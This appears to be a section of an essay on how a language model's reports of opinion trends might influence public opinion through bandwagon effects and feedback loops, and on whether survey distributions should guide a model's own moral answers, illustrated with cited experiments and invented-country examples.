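Catherine Marsh and John O'Brien ran an experiment in Britain in the 1980s in which they told some respondents that recent polls showed opinion moving towards staying in the Common Market, the forerunner of the EU, and told others it was moving towards leaving. According to MRS's *1989 landmark paper warns of fresh dangers in reporting of opinion polls*, this had a marked effect on how people said they would vote in a referendum. Comparing the results with an earlier survey on abortion showed that the effect depended on the topic. In *Back on the Bandwagon*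 (1985), the study based on that survey, Marsh suggested that poll findings about change, the least reliable kind, might also be the most influential.

Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues, in *How do opinion polls affect voters?*, found a similar effect among Danish voters, who moved towards parties reported as gaining support and, less strongly, away from those reported as losing it. The British replication team also cites studies in which dynamic messages made men more likely to identify as feminists and encouraged contact with immigrants.

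A reported trend can also provoke resistance. Kim and Shin (2026), in *Normative Influences and Climate Change Mitigation*, studied how climate sceptics respond to dynamic messages. Participants who felt more pressured had weaker environmental attitudes and intentions. If supporters and opponents react in opposite directions, reporting the trend could polarise a population without changing its average.

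Mentioning a trend may sometimes add nothing. In *Shifting peer norms, shifting behavior* (2026), adolescents responded equally well to "more and more youth choose to eat less meat" and "some youth choose to eat less meat". On this evidence, trend reports can probably shift weakly held political views, but the size of the shift is uncertain and the café results are a poor guide to it. None of these experiments used a language model's answers.

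### When the next survey records the response

Suppose a fifth of the adults in X read that agreement has risen by 6 points, and reading this raises agreement among them by 3 points. The next survey will then find agreement 0.6 points higher than it would otherwise have been. When the model includes this increase in the trend it reports, more readers respond, so its reports cause a small part of the rise they describe.

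Whether this matters in the long run depends on what readers respond to. If they respond in proportion to the reported rise, each reported point adds 0.1 points to the next survey. The additions shrink each time (0.6, 0.06, 0.006), and the original 6 points end up as

6 / (1 − 0.1) = 6.7 points

If readers respond only to the word "rising", their response adds the same 0.6 points to agreement whether it had risen by 6 points or by 1. Agreement could then keep rising after the original cause had gone, for as long as surveys kept recording a rise. Both versions assume that the effect lasts until the next survey, which may be years away.

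Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues (2017), in *Do Polls Influence Opinions?*, tested for such a loop. They asked Norwegians whether the country should accept more Syrian refugees and whether measles vaccination should be compulsory. Some respondents first saw a pie chart of earlier answers. Their answers were then charted for the next group, and so on. The first charts used only 10 to 15 answers, to make them likely to be wrong. The first refugee chart showed 40% support, but support in the next two groups was 52% and then 61%, so the low starting figure did not pull opinion down. Differences from the control groups were not statistically significant on either issue.

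This is good evidence against a rapid cascade, but weaker evidence against a small effect. Each round had about 425 people, half of whom saw a chart, which gives a margin of about 9.5 points on the difference in agreement. The charts also showed levels, not trends. However, among people who saw a chart, 25–29% fewer chose "neither agree nor disagree". A target that recorded only the average could miss this kind of feedback.

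To test for feedback from a model, researchers could randomly assign readers to see no answer, the latest shares, or the latest shares with the trend. They would then ask readers for their own views immediately and again months later. Each group would need about 4,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point effect when views are split nearly evenly.

That would show that readers respond, but not that national surveys record the response. To test the second point, a developer could randomly choose half of a survey's questions and have the model mention trends only on those. If opinion on them later moved further in the reported direction than opinion on the other questions, the reports would be the likely cause. An effect of 0.6 points would be very hard to detect, because the test would need about 260 questions with samples like those in the running example, even if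 sampling error were the only noise. If a survey result keeps rising after a model reports a rise, that is no evidence of feedback, since whatever caused the first rise may still be pushing it up.

A reported trend may also change what people say without changing what they think. Arnesen and colleagues discuss the "spiral of silence", in which people who believe they are in a minority stop voicing their views for fear of isolation. A list experiment, which hides individual answers from the interviewer, could help show whether people's views changed or only what they say.

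The dated, past-tense wording recommended earlier probably also reduces a trend's influence on readers, which is an advantage in a neutral report. In a review of the plan for the 2024 British experiment, published in Chambers (2022), *Can dynamic norm information reduce indicators of meat consumption?*, Gabriela Jiga-Boy worried that the experiment's message was too weak. Readers would learn that a figure had been increasing but not that the increase would continue, so they might assume that it could stop.

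In the meta-analysis, dynamic messages also had more effect when they described a general group, emphasised people and not just behaviour, covered a short period, or added that others approve. So "agreement rose from 40% in 2012 to 46% in 2018" should be less persuasive than "more and more people now think it's right to agree". A chart may also make a trend more persuasive, because a visual cue strengthened the dynamic message in the 2024 experiment, at least at first. But accuracy has to come first, so a model shouldn't present a sudden change as if it took a decade just to make it less persuasive.

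### Whether a population's views should guide the model's own

Besides asking the model to describe other people's opinions, users may ask what it thinks is right, or ask for advice that depends on a moral judgement. The developer has to decide whether the population's distribution of opinions should influence those answers.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* assumes that models should reflect contemporary opinion, without arguing for it at length. It also hypothesises that the average human distribution is the ideal goal, since no model can match every country at once. The best argument for reflecting public opinion is that a model's answers will otherwise be shaped by the views of its developers and annotators, whom nobody chose for that purpose. A survey is at least public, so outsiders can check a model against it.

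The best reply is that this is an argument against letting a company decide alone, but not for letting a survey decide instead. An average can also represent nobody. If 90% of people agree in one country and 10% in another, a model that gives each side equal weight matches neither country.

Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe rather than a benchmark, and warn developers against optimising for it indiscriminately, because a closer match to some groups could mean matching racist views, and a model that represented human opinion perfectly would also replicate human biases. They add that models which adapt well to each group could create echo chambers and worsen polarisation.

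A developer might answer that a probe is of little use if nobody may act on its results. Once the probe shows that a model represents people over 65 badly, any repair will raise the score for that group. Santurkar and colleagues can accept this, because they warn against *indiscriminate* optimisation. A developer can correct a caricature of older people's views without trying to maximise agreement with every group on every question. The developer must still choose which gaps to close, because the probe doesn't show which ones should be closed.

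The more basic objection is that neither majority support nor rising support makes a view right. Many people have agreed on things that were false or cruel. This objection seems correct, but there are two good replies.

Other people's judgements can be evidence. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 52% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If something such as a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 48%, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time. The theorem also assumes independence, so if people agree because a model told them that agreement was rising, their agreement adds little evidence. This feedback makes public opinion a worse guide.

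The second reply is that on some questions, what people want is part of what makes an answer right. Whether a greeting is polite depends on how local people take it, and residents' preferences matter when a town chooses between a park and a library. It is much harder to argue this way about whether a minority should have the same rights as everyone else.

It therefore makes sense to treat a distribution as strong guidance on conventions, one consideration on shared choices, and weak evidence on rights. A model can sometimes avoid the problem by reporting opinion without giving its own view. That doesn't work if a head teacher asks it to draft a fair hiring policy, because the draft will take a position.

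### Lagging, matching or anticipating

Two invented countries show what happens when opinion moves. In both, the law lets each school decide whether members of a religious minority may teach. In the first, support for a national right to teach rises from 40% in 2018 to 52% in 2024. In the second, support for a national ban rises by the same amount. If the model's own view follows the majority, it could lag behind the trend, match it or anticipate it:

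| Policy | Rising tolerance | Rising restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Lag: use the 2018 survey | Opposes the right to teach | Opposes the ban |
| Match: use the 2024 survey | Supports the right to teach | Supports the ban |
| Anticipate: extend the trend to 2030 | Supports it more strongly | Supports the ban more strongly |

Many people would want the model to match or anticipate the first country and lag behind the second. That may be right, but no rule about trends would produce that result, because the two countries' numbers are identical. It depends on a judgement that the minority should be able to teach. A developer who holds that judgement should state and defend it rather than present the model as following the public in one country and being prudent in the other.

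Lagging behind a trend gives a sudden panic time to pass, and it stops the model from changing its answers because of sampling error. With an effective sample of 800, the 52% has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so neither country clearly has a majority. But lagging also favours whatever people used to believe, including old prejudices.

Matching keeps the model current, but it makes the model's moral view depend on a threshold that a single survey can cross by chance. It also gives very little weight to the people most affected. If the minority is 5% of the population and every member opposes the ban, their opposition lowers national support by only a few points.

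Anticipating the trend is the worst of the three options. Extending it gives 64% support for the ban in 2030, but trends reverse, and the models in the studies of change often got the timing wrong. Anticipating also encourages preconformity, since a model that endorses the ban because it expects most people to do so soon could help create that majority.

On moral questions, it is better for a model to respond to the reasons for a change in opinion. If support for the right to teach rose because new evidence showed that pupils did just as well with these teachers, the model should take account of that evidence, as it should have even if opinion hadn't changed. If support for the ban rose after a false rumour, the rise gives the model no reason to change its view. A large shift in opinion is still a good reason for developers to check whether the model has missed an argument. When the model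 is describing public opinion, however, it should always match the surveys for the date in question.

### One country, one destination

All three policies treat a country as moving along a path, with the model behind it, level with it or ahead of it. Critics could call this essentialist. "X is becoming more restrictive" makes a country sound as if it has a single mind, and suggests that it is heading somewhere. Words such as "still", "already" and "behind" also imply that every country is on the same path.

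Reporting subgroups answers part of the charge. Suppose the second country's population is half urban and half rural:

| Support for the ban | 2018 | 2024 | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 40% | 32% | −8 | ±6.6 |
| Rural | 40% | 72% | +32 | ±6.5 |
| Country | 40% | 52% | +12 | ±4.8 |

The national figures are correct, but half the country moved the other way, so an answer that gave only the 12-point rise would misdescribe every city in the country. Messages about general groups had more influence in the meta-analysis, so naming specific groups may also reduce the dynamic norm effect.

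But "rural people are becoming more restrictive" repeats the mistake on a smaller scale, since 28% of them oppose the ban. Some of the divergence could also come from opponents of the ban moving to the cities, without anyone changing their mind. Splitting the groups further would show more of the variety, until the samples became too small to show anything. Dividing people by age, for example, might reveal a conflict within both the cities and the countryside that can't be seen in this table.

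A reader who learns that support for the ban rose, fell and rose again can see that the country was not moving toward a fixed destination, but may still assume that the latest rise will continue. Even the word "reversal" suggests that there was a proper direction to depart from.
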